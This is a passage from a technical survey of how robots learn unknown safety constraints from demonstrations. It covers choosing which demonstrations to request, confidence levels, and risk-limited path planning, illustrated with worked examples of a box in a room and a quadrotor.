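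In a 2020 simulation, a point-like robot had 100 demonstrations of going around an obstacle from (−25, 0) to the origin. The researchers chose two distant starts, (−70, 0) and (−60, −20). The controller couldn't complete the task from either start with these demonstrations alone, even after 30 iterations. With the expansion procedure, it reached both starts within 20 iterations. Its final runs averaged 29.4 steps from the first start and 22.4 from the second, without any new demonstrations. SAVED's best runs took 21 and 23 steps after training on 100 demonstrations from each new start. The controller therefore took about 40 per cent longer than SAVED from the first start and about the same time from the second. A simulated seven-joint arm reached its new start within 16 iterations.

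The controller never violated the constraint in these tests. The point robot made 100 runs from each new start, five in each of 20 iterations, which is far more evidence than a few illustrated plans. However, the runs aren't independent, because each iteration builds on the last. The controller also knew the obstacle in advance.

After two iterations on the original goal, the researchers moved the goal for both the point robot and the arm. The controllers worked immediately, reaching the new goals without hitting the obstacle. For the point robot, the researchers also increased the goal's radius from 1 to 7 so that more of the earlier runs would pass through it. The wider goal made the transfer easier, and the new goals already lay among the states the controllers could handle.

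A further test combined both procedures on a simulated pendulum that started hanging down, with no demonstrations. The controller expanded its set of starts upwards until the set included the upright position, then switched the goal to upright. By iteration 18 the cost was zero, but by then the run also started upright, so this result shows that the controller could keep the pendulum balanced, not that it could swing it up at no cost.

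Expansion also needs a suitable measure of distance and a way to travel outwards from the goal. A cart that can roll down a hill to its goal but can't climb back up would never reach the hilltop on an excursion, so the controller couldn't add the hilltop to its starts, even though the trip down might be easy.

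## Deciding when to collect more demonstrations

More demonstrations can enlarge the certified region, without routing the planner through undecided states. In the closed room, where a wall fills the passage under the box, no certified path leads from (1, 8) to (9, 8). If an expert then moves in a straight line from (1, 9) to (9, 9), the demonstration shows that h is at most 9. This certifies the strip above the box, which allows a route of length 8.32 over the box.

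The new strip covers only 2 of the room's 100 units, but it joins the two halves. For randomly placed starts and goals, the share of tasks with a certified path rises from 32 to 67 per cent. A second run under the box from (1, 2.5), made before the wall went up, would have added no information because, like the first run, it fits every h between 3 and 11.

Robot learning in general shows a milder version of this pattern. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), robots generalise better when trained on a wider variety of environments and objects, while further demonstrations in the same setting bring diminishing returns.

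### Choosing which task to demonstrate

The pass at y = 9 reconnects the room, but h could still be anywhere between 3 and 9. Asking the expert to cross from (1, 3) to (9, 3) would reveal more. With the passage closed, an expert who takes the shortest path has to climb over the box and turn at its top corners, which gives h exactly. If the box reaches the ceiling, the expert reports that the task is impossible, and the learner can stop looking for a way over.

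With the passage open, the same request is much less useful, because the expert would go under the box whenever h is above 4. The best height to request is then y = 6. If h is uniformly distributed between 3 and 11, the expert's path for a crossing there touches the top of the box half the time, more often than for a crossing at any other height.

In 2024, *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) still listed this kind of active choice as future work. Qiu and colleagues published a method for it in December 2025, for constraints whose shape the learner doesn't know in advance. Each round has five steps:

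1. Find where the demonstrations touch the constraint. At each time step, the learner checks whether the KKT conditions can hold without any influence from the unknown constraint. If they can't, the path must be touching the constraint there, and the same conditions show in which direction the forbidden side lies.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to these points, and draw several plausible constraints from it. The process also gives a variance for every state, which measures how much the plausible constraints disagree there.
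3. On the boundary of each sampled constraint, find the state with the highest variance.
4. Choose a start and a goal on either side of that state, so that the straight line between them cuts just inside the sampled forbidden set. An expert who wants a short path then has to bend around the boundary, and should touch it close to the uncertain state.
5. Collect the demonstrations and refit the model.

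Step 4 suits a boundary that bulges outwards. For one that curves inwards, Qiu and colleagues place the start and goal on a line that crosses the boundary at right angles. Which way the boundary curves is unknown, so they request both demonstrations.

They compared the method with one that picked starts and goals at random, and measured the share of sampled states that each classified correctly as allowed or forbidden:

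| Simulated system | Forbidden set | Chosen tasks | Random tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle (four state variables) | Three curved shapes, learned separately | 99.96%, 100%, 99.56% | 97.88%, 99.12%, 94.92% |
| Quadcopter (twelve state variables) | Hourglass | 99.19% | 94.23% |
| Point mass in three dimensions | Three overlapping ellipsoids | 99.14% | 97.24% |
| Point mass in two dimensions | The same three curved shapes and a box | 99.52%, 99.60%, 99.56%, 97.62% | 99.00%, 98.68%, 96.52%, 96.92% |

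For the first unicycle shape, this means one wrong state out of 2,500 instead of 53. The smallest gain was about half a percentage point, for the same shape with the two-dimensional point mass. With chosen tasks, accuracy was lowest for the box, perhaps because the Gaussian process tends to produce smooth boundaries and a box has corners. Qiu and colleagues also report better results for a seven-joint arm, in simulation and on hardware, but give no accuracy figure because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

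The method runs for three iterations by default, and each round of requests is for up to two demonstrations per sampled constraint. The paper doesn't give the total number of demonstrations, so its results don't show how much of an expert's time the method would take.

Qiu and colleagues also did not test planning with the learned constraints. Most of the random method's errors lay near the boundaries, where short paths tend to run, so the improvement probably matters for planning. But a small error can block every route while barely changing the accuracy over the whole space or the area that stored boxes cover. The method is also designed to reduce uncertainty everywhere, even where it would not affect future tasks. For example, if every future task lay to the left of the box, a planner would not need the value of h.

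*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) lets the learner choose individual states instead of whole tasks. The learner travels to a state, tries an action and observes what the expert would do there. For every state and action, it keeps an upper limit on the error in its estimated constraint, which eventually shrinks as visits accumulate. One version uses this limit as a reward, so the learner seeks out the states and actions where its estimate could be most wrong. A second version explores only with policies that could still be the best. The number of samples that suffices grows with the number of states and actions, and quadruples when the permitted error is halved.

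On four simulated grids, the second version learned from fewer samples than the first version and four standard exploration strategies. On two of the grids, the learned constraint never fully matched the true one because some forbidden cells had no effect on the expert's best route. The method is risky outside a simulator because the learner has to visit states that may be forbidden, and demonstrations avoid this risk only if the expert, rather than the learner, moves through the states.

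### Setting a confidence level

In the method of Yue and colleagues, the user sets how accurate the learned constraints should be and with what probability, but a constraint within the permitted error can still be slightly too loose. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead learn a constraint that should be at least as strict as the true one with probability λ, a confidence level set by the user.

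For each trajectory τ, they define φ(τ) as the share of people who would judge it safe. The learner doesn't know this share, so it represents its uncertainty by a Beta distribution, a standard distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. A neural network sets the two parameters of the distribution, α₁ and α₂, by comparing τ with every expert trajectory. Roughly, α₁ − 1 counts the evidence that τ is safe and α₂ − 1 the evidence that it isn't. The learner then scores τ with a cautious value φ*(τ), chosen so that

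P( φ(τ) ≥ φ*(τ) ) = λ

Suppose λ is 90 per cent and all the evidence favours safety. With a count of 5, the cautious score is 0.1^(1/6), or 0.68. With a count of 50, it is 0.1^(1/51), or 0.96. A learner that used the average of the distribution would give the first case a score of 0.86, so it would be less cautious when it has little data. The method alternates between training a policy under the cautious constraint and updating the constraint.

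A learner can reach almost any confidence level with very few demonstrations by forbidding nearly everything, so the user also sets a minimum reward for the policy. If the policy trained under the cautious constraint earns less than this, the method reports that there are too few demonstrations. More demonstrations allow a looser constraint at the same confidence level, and the process repeats until the policy reaches the minimum reward.

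Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots and two highway driving tasks, and repeated every experiment 50 times. With λ at 70 per cent, the violation rate during training fell below 30 per cent for four of the five robots. The exception was a pendulum task that rewards the robot for moving towards the forbidden side. In further tests on a simulated walking robot:

- With λ at 80 per cent and 100, 200 or 300 expert trajectories, violations eventually fell below 20 per cent each time, and the reward rose with the number of trajectories.
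- With 150 trajectories and λ at 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent, a higher confidence brought fewer violations but less reward.
- As the researchers raised the required reward from 1,000 to 2,000, the minimum number of trajectories increased.

These violation rates don't directly test the confidence level, which is the probability that a learned constraint is strict enough. The rates count trajectories, and a single constraint that is too loose could let every trajectory violate the true one. For the pendulum, the violation rate stayed high even with 300 trajectories, so more data did not always fix the problem. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't guarantee zero violations and assumes infallible experts. Each experiment with the simulated robots took about 80 hours on average, so repeatedly adding a few demonstrations and retraining is slow.

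A certified region gives a stronger guarantee than a confidence level of 70 or 80 per cent, but it depends on an assumed form for the constraint. The 2024 method doesn't need that assumption, but it indicates only that the learner needs more demonstrations, not which ones to collect next.

Two methods from 2026 don't use a confidence level set by the user. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* gives demonstrated behaviour higher scores than behaviour in states no expert visited, but has no comparable test of whether there are enough demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier uncertainty-aware methods, including the one from 2024, for needing online interaction, which their own method avoids. They tested planning from 20 starts in each of four simulated mazes. Their robot violated the constraint in 4 to 9 per cent of time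 steps, against 14 to 21 per cent for an earlier method that also had data from possibly unsafe behaviour. Planning with the true constraint still led to violations in up to 6 per cent of time steps, because the robot cut corners while following the planned path. Their learned constraint has no confidence level, so a user can't tell from it whether another demonstration would help.

### When another demonstration is worth its cost

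A reward target can also be impossible to reach. If the user wants the robot to cross from (1, 8) to (9, 8) in 8 units and the top of the box is at h = 9, no number of demonstrations will help.

The best allowed path never enters the certified-unsafe region, so it can't cost less than the optimistic plan. Further demonstrations can therefore reduce the certified plan's cost by at most the difference between the two plans. With the passage open, the certified route for this crossing has length 15.42 and the optimistic one 8, so more demonstrations could shorten each crossing by at most 7.42. If the two plans cost the same, the robot can stop asking for demonstrations, however large the undecided region is.

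A belief about h lets us calculate the expected saving as well as the maximum. If h is uniformly distributed between 3 and 11, the best path for this crossing has an average length of 9.03. Having the expert demonstrate the crossing would reveal that path and save an average of 6.38 units per crossing. If collecting the demonstration is equivalent to 100 units of travel, the total expected saving exceeds that after 16 crossings. In the closed room, there is no certified plan to compare with, so the saving is the loss that a refusal would cause.

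*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) studies a similar stopping rule for robots that learn a reward instead of a constraint. The robot samples many reward functions that could explain the demonstrations. For each one, it calculates its regret, which is how far its policy falls short of the best policy, as a fraction of how far a random policy falls short. It stops asking for demonstrations when it is confident that its regret is below the user's threshold for at least 95 per cent of the plausible rewards.

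The same rule could work with constraints sampled from a belief. In the open room, the certified route is 7.42 units longer than the best path with probability 5/8, so a robot that tolerates at most 1 unit of regret should keep asking for demonstrations. After a demonstration of the crossing, the regret for that task is zero.

In simulations, letting the robot choose the state for its next demonstration cut the number of states it needed by about 13 per cent. Trinh and colleagues also tested the stopping rule with 11 people on a grid task and a driving task. The robot stopped after demonstrations in 22 per cent of the states in the grid task and 25 per cent in the driving task, while under two simpler rules it needed between 45 and 69 per cent. It needed over 60 per cent fewer demonstrations from people than from a simulated expert who picked states at random, and the researchers suspect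 that people chose informative examples without being asked. Randomly chosen tasks may therefore be a weak baseline for active methods, and the method of Qiu and colleagues might have a smaller advantage over tasks chosen by a thoughtful human teacher.

The number of demonstrations needed also depends on what the learner already knows. When Zhang and colleagues gave the learner the form of the constraint and left one number unknown, it needed only one expert trajectory to estimate a simulated running robot's limit as −2.98, close to the true value of −3. For a four-legged robot with the same limit, the estimate was −2.05, and the demonstration fitted the KKT conditions less well. Such a poor fit suggests that the robot needs a better demonstration, and adding more like it may not help.

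### Whom to ask

An active learner requests demonstrations where its estimate of the constraint is least certain, so the expert has to know the constraint there. An expert who can see the top of the box can safely pass over it at y = 9. An operator who sees only the robot's sensor data would be guessing, and a demonstration would just move the risk from the planner to the operator.

Qiu and colleagues accept a requested start or goal if the model gives it at least a 55 per cent chance of being safe, or 30 per cent for some starts. They often treat these limits as penalties in the optimisation rather than hard constraints. This does no harm in simulation, but a human expert needs to be free to refuse a request. A refusal suggests that the requested start or goal is forbidden or that no safe path connects the two.

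The demonstrator's skill also matters. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) notes that novices who control a robot remotely tend to move more slowly, make more errors and give less steady demonstrations than experts. In constraint learning, an unnecessary detour can look like evidence of an obstacle, so the planner may avoid a good route. A demonstration that enters a forbidden area is worse, because the learner will treat the forbidden states as safe.

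*Physical AI* includes setup, calibration, resetting the scene and discarding failed recordings in the cost of demonstrations, along with recording time. *Learning Where it Matters* (2026) compared human operators with an automated scheme on tasks such as inserting LEGO bricks. In the same time, the automated scheme collected three to five times as many episodes, mainly because nobody had to reset the scene by hand. It also covered the critical part of the task evenly, while the operators covered it sparsely. On difficult tasks, the operators failed more often and came under considerable strain. But the automated scheme depends on the robot's own attempts, so it is better suited to tasks where a failure misplaces a brick than to tasks where the robot could hit a customer.

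An interface can prevent some operator slips. The system in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (2026) converts each human command into a motion that satisfies the task's constraints before the robot carries it out. It can only enforce constraints that somebody has specified, so it would keep an operator clear of the known wall but not of the unknown top of the box.

Another option is to demonstrate in simulation. In *MANIGUARD* (2026), a person controls a simulated arm while a monitor labels every step against a formal safety rule. Mistakes in simulation damage nothing, but the simulator must reproduce the constraint that matters on the real robot.

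People can also judge motions instead of performing them. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) have a person watch runs of a robot's existing policy, possibly in simulation, and stop any run that becomes unsafe. The learner marks as suspect every state within a certain distance of one where the person stopped a run. It sets the distance so that, on average, the suspect region contains at least a chosen share of the states where the same policy would go wrong in future.

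The method works with as few as 25 stopped runs, but with that many it can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/26, or about 4 per cent, unless it marks every state as suspect. In 30 quadcopter flights across six navigation tasks, avoiding the suspect region made the original controller safer. The guarantee covers only errors of the policy that the person watched, and it doesn't certify that states outside the suspect region are safe.

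Such judgements could be very efficient for the box. If a person who knows the room watches a simulated crossing at y = 7 and says whether it is safe, the answer narrows the range of h from 8 units to 4. Two more well-placed questions reduce it to 1 without anyone having to steer a robot over the box.

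## Choosing how much risk to accept in undecided space

Sometimes a robot can't get another demonstration or can't wait for one. If the certified route is too long or doesn't exist, the robot must either refuse the task or cross undecided space. A planner with a belief over the constraints consistent with the demonstrations can calculate the risk of each crossing and weigh it against the cost.

### The probability that a whole path is allowed

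In their 2020 paper on uncertainty-aware planning, Chou and colleagues define a path's safety probability as the share of the belief under which the whole path is allowed. For a path ξ, let Θ_s be the set of consistent parameter values that allow every state on ξ. Then

P(ξ is safe) = ∫ b(θ) dθ, taken over Θ_s

In the room, a path that crosses the undecided column at height y = a is safe if the top of the box, at height h, is no higher than a. If h is uniformly distributed between 3 and 11, the path is safe with probability (a − 3)/8. For the straight line at y = 8, this probability is 0.625.

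Suppose the planner checks the line at x = 4.5, 5 and 5.5, and each state is allowed with probability 0.625. The same number, h, determines whether each state is allowed, so either the whole line is allowed or all of these states are forbidden. The whole line is therefore allowed with probability 0.625. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.24, which would be right if each state had its own independent chance of being forbidden. If the planner checks ten states instead, the product falls below 0.01, although the path hasn't changed.

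*On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi, 2023) shows that if a planner treats the collision risk at each step as independent, the calculated collision probability tends to 1 as the path is divided more finely. The paper describes three situations that call for different calculations. Falling debris can hit a robot at any moment, so independence is a fair approximation. For a pillar in a fixed but unknown position, the planner calculates once the probability that the pillar stands anywhere in the area the robot sweeps. For a boat in a minefield, each move adds risk only from water the boat has not yet covered. A learned constraint resembles the pillar, because the top of the box doesn't move while the robot is crossing.

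Multiplying cell probabilities can also make a path look safer than it is. On the grid of 25 cells, the demonstrations left two cells undecided, at least one of which is forbidden. If the three remaining possibilities are equally likely, each cell is allowed with probability 1/3. Multiplying gives a path through both cells a 1/9 probability of being safe, but the correct probability is zero because the two cells can't both be allowed.

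Adding up the risks of the separate states never understates the risk of the path, but the sum may be too high to be useful. For the three states at y = 8 it is 1.125, which is more than any probability can be. *Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023) criticises both adding and multiplying as overly conservative, and checks the collision probability at each position on the path separately. This check can be too lenient when the constraint is fixed but unknown. For example, a limit of 70 per cent per state would accept the path through both undecided grid cells, even though that path is certain to violate the constraint.

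If the robot crosses at y = 9 ten times in the same room, the probability that it ever hits the box is 25 per cent, the same as for a single crossing, because h does not change. If it crosses once at y = 9 in each of ten rooms with independent heights, the probability is 94 per cent. A user who sets a risk limit therefore has to decide whether it covers one plan or a whole deployment.

### Three rules for choosing a path

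Chou and colleagues consider three ways to use the safety probability:

- minimise the cost among paths whose risk is at most ε, the risk limit;
- minimise the risk;
- minimise the cost divided by the safety probability.

Suppose the robot in the open room chooses among four paths from (1, 8) to (9, 8). Three go straight to (4, a), across to (6, a) and then straight to the goal, each with a different value of a. The fourth is the certified path under the box.

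| Path | Cost | Safety probability | Cost ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at y = 8 | 8.00 | 0.625 | 12.80 |
| Cross at y = 9 | 8.32 | 0.75 | 11.10 |
| Cross at y = 10 | 9.21 | 0.875 | 10.53 |
| Under the box | 15.42 | 1 | 15.42 |

With a risk limit of 40 per cent, the planner takes the straight line. At 25 per cent it crosses at y = 9, at 15 per cent at y = 10, and at 10 per cent it goes under the box. If it can cross at any height, it chooses y = 11 − 8ε for a risk limit ε between 12.5 and 37.5 per cent, so the cost rises smoothly as the limit gets stricter. Just below 12.5 per cent, the cost jumps from 9.21 to 15.42, because the belief gives a probability of one eighth to boxes that reach the ceiling, and no crossing above the box can avoid those. If a wall fills the passage, no plan meets a limit below 12.5 per cent.

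A planner that minimises risk always returns a path if any path obeys the known limits. It sends the robot under the box in the open room and across at y = 10 in the closed one. This suits tasks that the robot has to attempt anyway, but the planner ignores path cost, so it would send the robot under the box even if that route were a hundred times longer.

Minimising cost divided by safety probability gives the crossing at y = 10. If attempts are independent, and each costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected total cost up to the first success is c/p. In the room, a second attempt at the same height would fail if the first did, so the ratio is only a rule of thumb. Chou and colleagues justify it with earlier results on sequential decisions, which give approximation guarantees for policies that minimise this ratio at every stage. They use it when the aim is a low expected cost,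 and they minimise risk when the aim is few violations.

The ratio doesn't take into account how bad a violation is. Suppose hitting the box costs the equivalent of V units of travel, on top of the length of the path. The expected cost of a plan is then

c + (1 − p)V

Of the four paths, the straight line is best if V is below 2.6, the crossing at y = 9 if V is between 2.6 and 7.1, the crossing at y = 10 if V is between 7.1 and 49.6, and the path under the box if V is higher. The ratio rule selects y = 10 regardless of V, so it treats a stack of empty cartons the same as a cabinet full of glass. A risk limit also leaves out the damage, but the user can consider it when setting ε.

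The ratio also depends on costs that all the paths share. If loading the robot adds 35 units to every plan, the ratio becomes 50.53 for the crossing at y = 10 and 50.42 for the certified path under the box, so the planner switches to the certified path. Switching would make sense if the robot had to reload after each failure, but otherwise the loading cost shouldn't affect the choice.

*Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (2019) compares similar criteria for planning with a belief over a finite list of task rules, written as logical formulas about the order of events. A planner can satisfy the most likely formula, as many formulas as possible, the formulas with the greatest total probability, or enough of the most likely formulas for their combined probability to reach a threshold. For formulas inferred from demonstrations, the paper recommends the greatest total probability, which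 corresponds to minimising risk. It suggests using only the most likely formulas to save computation when a few of them have most of the probability. In the room with a uniform belief, all values of h are equally likely, so the "most likely" criterion doesn't select a path.

### How the prior changes the stated risk

All of these probabilities depend on the prior. In an appendix, Chou and colleagues also consider a prior proportional to the size of the forbidden box. The box in the room has a fixed width and a height of h − 2, so its probability density is (h − 2)/40 for h between 3 and 11. The probability that a crossing at y = a is safe becomes

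P(h ≤ a) = ((a − 2)² − 1)/80

| Path | Safety probability, uniform prior | Safety probability, size-weighted prior | Cost ÷ probability, size-weighted prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at y = 8 | 0.625 | 0.44 | 18.29 |
| Cross at y = 9 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 13.87 |
| Cross at y = 10 | 0.875 | 0.79 | 11.70 |
| Under the box | 1 | 1 | 15.42 |

The ratio rule still selects the crossing at y = 10, and the minimum-risk rule still selects the path under the box, but the choice changes under a risk limit. With a limit of 25 per cent, the planner switches from y = 9 to y = 10. With a limit of 20 per cent, it switches from the crossing at y = 10 to the path under the box, which has a cost two thirds higher.

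The demonstration fits every height from 3 to 11 equally well, so the relative weights of those heights come entirely from the prior. If the planner assumes a uniform distribution but boxes follow the size-weighted one, then with a risk limit of 25 per cent it will cross at y = 9 and hit the box 40 per cent of the time. Evidence for choosing between the priors has to come from elsewhere, such as measurements of boxes in similar rooms.

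The probability of safety also depends on the range of the prior. Under a uniform prior, the probability that the crossing at y = 10 is safe would fall from 0.875 to 7/16, or 0.44, if the learner allowed values of h up to 19 instead of 11. Inside the room, every value above 10 describes the same box, one that reaches the ceiling. The certified region would be the same with either range, because it depends only on which constraints are possible.

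Chou and colleagues also found that paths were more cautious under the size-weighted prior, in a case much like the room. They leave the study of other priors to future work.

### Adding up the safe part of the consistent set

In the room, finding the safety probability takes one subtraction and one division. With 7 or 30 unknown numbers, Θ_s can have a complicated shape, and the shape changes with every path the planner considers. The 2020 method simplifies the problem by filling part of the consistent set with boxes in parameter space, where each point represents a complete constraint.

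The learner first has to find F. A solver looks for the largest box of parameter values throughout which the demonstrations satisfy the KKT conditions, removes that box from the search, and repeats until no such box is left. Chou and colleagues prove that the boxes cover all of F if this procedure stops, and that it stops after finitely many rounds when the forbidden set is a union of axis-aligned boxes. For other forms of constraint, they use zonotopes, which are like boxes but can have slanted sides.

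The planner then chooses a path ξ and a fixed number N of parameter boxes B₁, …, B_N together. With a uniform prior, it solves

minimise the cost of ξ, such that

- ξ connects the start and goal and obeys all known limits;
- every θ in every box allows the whole of ξ;
- the boxes lie inside F and don't overlap;
- vol(B₁) + … + vol(B_N) ≥ (1 − ε) vol(F).

For the crossing at y = 9, a single box is enough, the interval from 3 to 9, whose length is 6 out of 8. To minimise risk instead, the planner drops the limit and maximises the total volume.

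Any path this method returns meets the risk limit under the belief. The boxes don't overlap, so no constraint counts twice. They lie inside F and contain only constraints that allow the path, so their total volume can't exceed that of Θ_s. Dividing the boxes' total volume by the volume of F therefore gives a lower bound on the probability that the path is safe.

The path may still cost more than necessary, because a few boxes may not fill Θ_s. Suppose that the top and right side of a forbidden box are both unknown, so that its upper right corner is equally likely to be anywhere in a unit square. A path running diagonally from the square's upper left corner to its lower right is safe if the box's corner lies below it, which has probability 1/2. The safe parameter values form a triangle. One axis-aligned box inside this triangle covers at most a quarter of the square, and four cover at most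 40 per cent. With a risk limit of 50 per cent, the planner would therefore reject this path, even though it meets the limit, and look for one with a higher cost. Using more boxes reduces this loss but slows down the solver.

The volume condition is also hard to solve exactly because the volume of a box is the product of its side lengths. Chou and colleagues describe a faster version that replaces each volume with its d-th root, where d is the number of unknowns. If F has volume 1 and seven dimensions, for example, a box with 1 per cent of the volume would count as 52 per cent. A path that meets the limit in this version may therefore not meet the original limit, in which case the planner has to tighten the limit step by step until the path does.

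In practice, they minimised risk by adding boxes one at a time and keeping the earlier ones fixed. Each box is still valid, so the calculated safety probability remains a lower bound. But the search can miss the safest path if satisfying the constraints in the first box rules out satisfying a larger group elsewhere.

The method works for priors whose integral over a box has a formula and whose shape meets a further condition. The uniform and size-weighted priors both qualify.

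### Planning with samples from the belief

For curved constraints or complicated dynamics, the box method often gives a planning problem that is too hard to solve, so Chou and colleagues draw a finite number of constraints from the belief and plan with those, using two existing planners.

Minimum Constraint Removal gradually builds a network of possible paths and looks for the one that violates the fewest sampled constraints. This approximates the minimum-risk rule. In one example, the learner had to find four unknown coefficients of a curved boundary from a single uninformative demonstration. The planner found a path that violated one of 100 sampled constraints and was safe under the true constraint. Finding the consistent set took 30 minutes, and planning took 30 seconds.

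The other planner comes from the Blindfolded Traveler's Problem, in which an agent crosses a network without knowing which edges are blocked. It estimates each edge's safety probability from the samples and adds a penalty for risky edges:

edge cost − β log P(edge is safe)

Here β sets the weight of risk relative to cost. Adding logarithms along a path is equivalent to multiplying the edge probabilities, so this planner treats the edges as independent. If one obstacle could block several consecutive edges, the planner counts the same risk several times.

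With either planner, the path's true risk may exceed the limit, because the result depends on which constraints the learner sampled. Suppose the robot in the room samples five heights and the highest is 9. A crossing at y = 9 satisfies all five samples, but its true risk is 25 per cent. The estimated risk also tends to be too low because the planner picks the path that does best on these samples.

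One remedy is to fix the path and test it on new samples, but measuring a small risk takes many of them. A path with a true risk of 4 per cent would violate at most one of 100 samples about 9 per cent of the time, so a single violation in 100 isn't strong evidence that the risk is 1 per cent.

### The quadrotor with an unknown payload

The quadrotor test in which no 30-step plan could be certified shows what minimising risk can achieve. Chou and colleagues simulated a quadrotor carrying a load of unknown weight past an obstacle. They represented the weight as an unknown limit on the squared size of the control command. The obstacle was described by six more unknown numbers, for a total of seven.

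A single demonstration left the obstacle's extent in one direction uncertain. It also showed that squared commands up to 97.85 were safe, but the true limit could be anywhere from there to 100. The new task started from a lower position, so the quadrotor had to climb over the obstacle or go around it. It could detect a collision with a bump sensor or an excessive command with a torque sensor, and switch to another plan in either case.

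The first plan climbed over every obstacle consistent with the demonstration, but needed a command that might exceed the control limit. Under the belief, it had a 69.10 per cent probability of being safe. If the control limit was the only source of risk, the largest squared command must have been about 98.51, because the share of possible limits above that value is (100 − 98.51)/(100 − 97.85), or 69 per cent. The two runs shown in the paper are consistent with this estimate. With a true limit of 98.27, the quadrotor violated the limit in the first time step, and with a limit of 98.55 it reached the goal without a violation.

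Chou and colleagues drew the true constraints uniformly from the consistent set and compared the policy with two others. The sampling planner drew constraints from the belief one by one and tried to satisfy them all. When this became impossible, it used the last plan that had worked. The optimistic planner kept a small margin around the certified-unsafe region.

| Planner | Violations before reaching the goal (mean ± standard deviation) |
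|---|---|
| Minimum-risk | 0.54 ± 0.94 |
| Sampled constraints | 1.30 ± 1.36 |
| Optimistic | 9.10 ± 4.65 |

The sampling planner stops as soon as its sampled constraints conflict, so a demanding constraint drawn early can end the search even though another plan would satisfy most of the belief. The minimum-risk planner instead chooses which constraints to give up.

The paper also gives the share of the remaining belief that each successive plan satisfied: 69.10 per cent for the first, then 54.90, 56.33, 73.91 and 98.00 per cent for the plans used after one, two, three and four violations. These figures allow a check of the mean. The quadrotor suffers exactly one violation if the first plan fails and the second succeeds, which has probability 0.3090 × 0.5490, or 17.0 per cent. The other cases follow in the same way:

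| Violations | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69.1% |
| 1 | 17.0% |
| 2 | 7.9% |
| 3 | 4.5% |
| 4 | 1.6% |
| 5 or more | 0.03% |

The mean is the sum of the probabilities of at least one violation, at least two, and so on:

0.3090 + 0.1394 + 0.0609 + 0.0159 + 0.0003 = 0.53

The standard deviation comes to 0.93. Both values are within 0.01 of the reported ones, and Chou and colleagues found that the calculated probabilities closely matched 500,000 simulated trials. These matches confirm that the method adds up the belief correctly but, as in the maze, they can't show that the belief suits real loads and obstacles.

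The outcomes were also more uneven than the mean of 0.54 suggests. More than two thirds of the runs had no violation, while about 14 per cent had two or more. The lowest-risk plan the method found still had a 31 per cent chance of at least one violation. That may be acceptable when a violation means briefly exceeding a torque limit, but hardly when it means dropping the load on someone. In that case the robot should refuse the task or ask for more time, since the 30-step limit ruled out the certified plans.

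The averages in the table are better evidence than the two illustrated runs, which somewhat exaggerate the method's advantage. In those runs, the optimistic planner had 25 and 15 violations and the sampling planner had 6 and 4, all well above their averages.

### A risk limit without an assumed shape

The box method needs a parameterization, and its computation grows quickly with the number of boxes in the forbidden set. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2022) replaced the parameterization with a Gaussian process fitted to the demonstrations. Qiu and colleagues later fitted a Gaussian process to demonstrations too.

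For any K states on a path, the process gives a joint Gaussian distribution of the constraint values g(x₁), …, g(x_K), with a covariance for every pair. The path's safety probability is

P( g(x₁) ≤ 0 and … and g(x_K) ≤ 0 )

Standard software can compute this quickly. The calculation includes the covariances because multiplying the separate probabilities would treat the states as independent. Suppose two states are each allowed with probability 1/2. The probability that both are allowed is 0.25 if their constraint values are independent, but 0.43 if the values have a correlation of 0.9, as they might for neighbouring states.

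The planner grows a tree of paths from the start. To add a branch, it

1. picks a random target state and finds the nearest state already in the tree;
2. simulates a short motion from there towards the target;
3. computes the joint safety probability of the whole path from the start to the new state;
4. keeps the new state only if that probability is at least 1 − δ, where δ is the risk limit.

The planner returns the first path it finds to the goal, without trying to minimise the cost. Any path it returns meets the limit under the learned distribution at the time steps the planner checked. Extending a path can't raise its safety probability, so a branch that has already passed through uncertain states can take on less further risk.

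In 2022, Chou and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a car that had to stay below a certain elevation, a quadrotor avoiding two boxes or a tree-shaped obstacle, and an arm with three joints. They measured how many states the learned constraint misclassified. The table gives the errors for the process's mean estimate and for a cautious version that classifies a state as safe only if the estimate is at least one standard deviation on the safe side.

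| Task | Demonstrations | Wrongly safe, average | Wrongly unsafe, average | Wrongly safe, cautious | Wrongly unsafe, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 9 | 1.74% | 0.42% | 0.32% | 58.8% |
| Quadrotor, two boxes | 24 | 3.23% | 1.65% | 0.46% | 81.1% |
| Quadrotor, tree | 25 | 0.59% | 0.73% | 0.06% | 11.1% |
| Arm | 50 | 1.40% | 0.66% | 0.16% | 57.3% |

The researchers' earlier method, which fits upright boxes, was exact on the two-box task because they gave it the number of boxes. On the other three tasks, it wrongly marked 6 to 17 per cent of the states as safe, even though its solver ran for one to six hours. It couldn't represent a hillside or a tree with a manageable number of boxes.

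The planner uses the joint probability, not the cautious version, but the cautious figures show how much space a strict risk limit removes. A path can be safe with probability 0.9 only if each of its states is allowed with probability at least 0.9. The cautious version's margin of one standard deviation requires only 0.84, so a planner with a risk limit of 10 per cent must avoid every state that the cautious version excludes. In the car task, that is at least 59 per cent of the states, all of them truly allowed. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that the plans stay close to the demonstrations and may restrict the robot needlessly.

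Each plan had to be safe with a probability of at least 0.9. The paper shows five plans for the car and six for the quadrotor near the tree, all of which satisfied the true constraint, and two plans for the arm. Planning took 3 minutes on average for the car, 90 seconds for the quadrotor and 2 minutes for the arm. The paper doesn't report how often plans violated the constraint over a larger set of tasks, so there is no measured rate to compare with the 10 per cent limit. It also doesn't report how often the search failed to find a plan.

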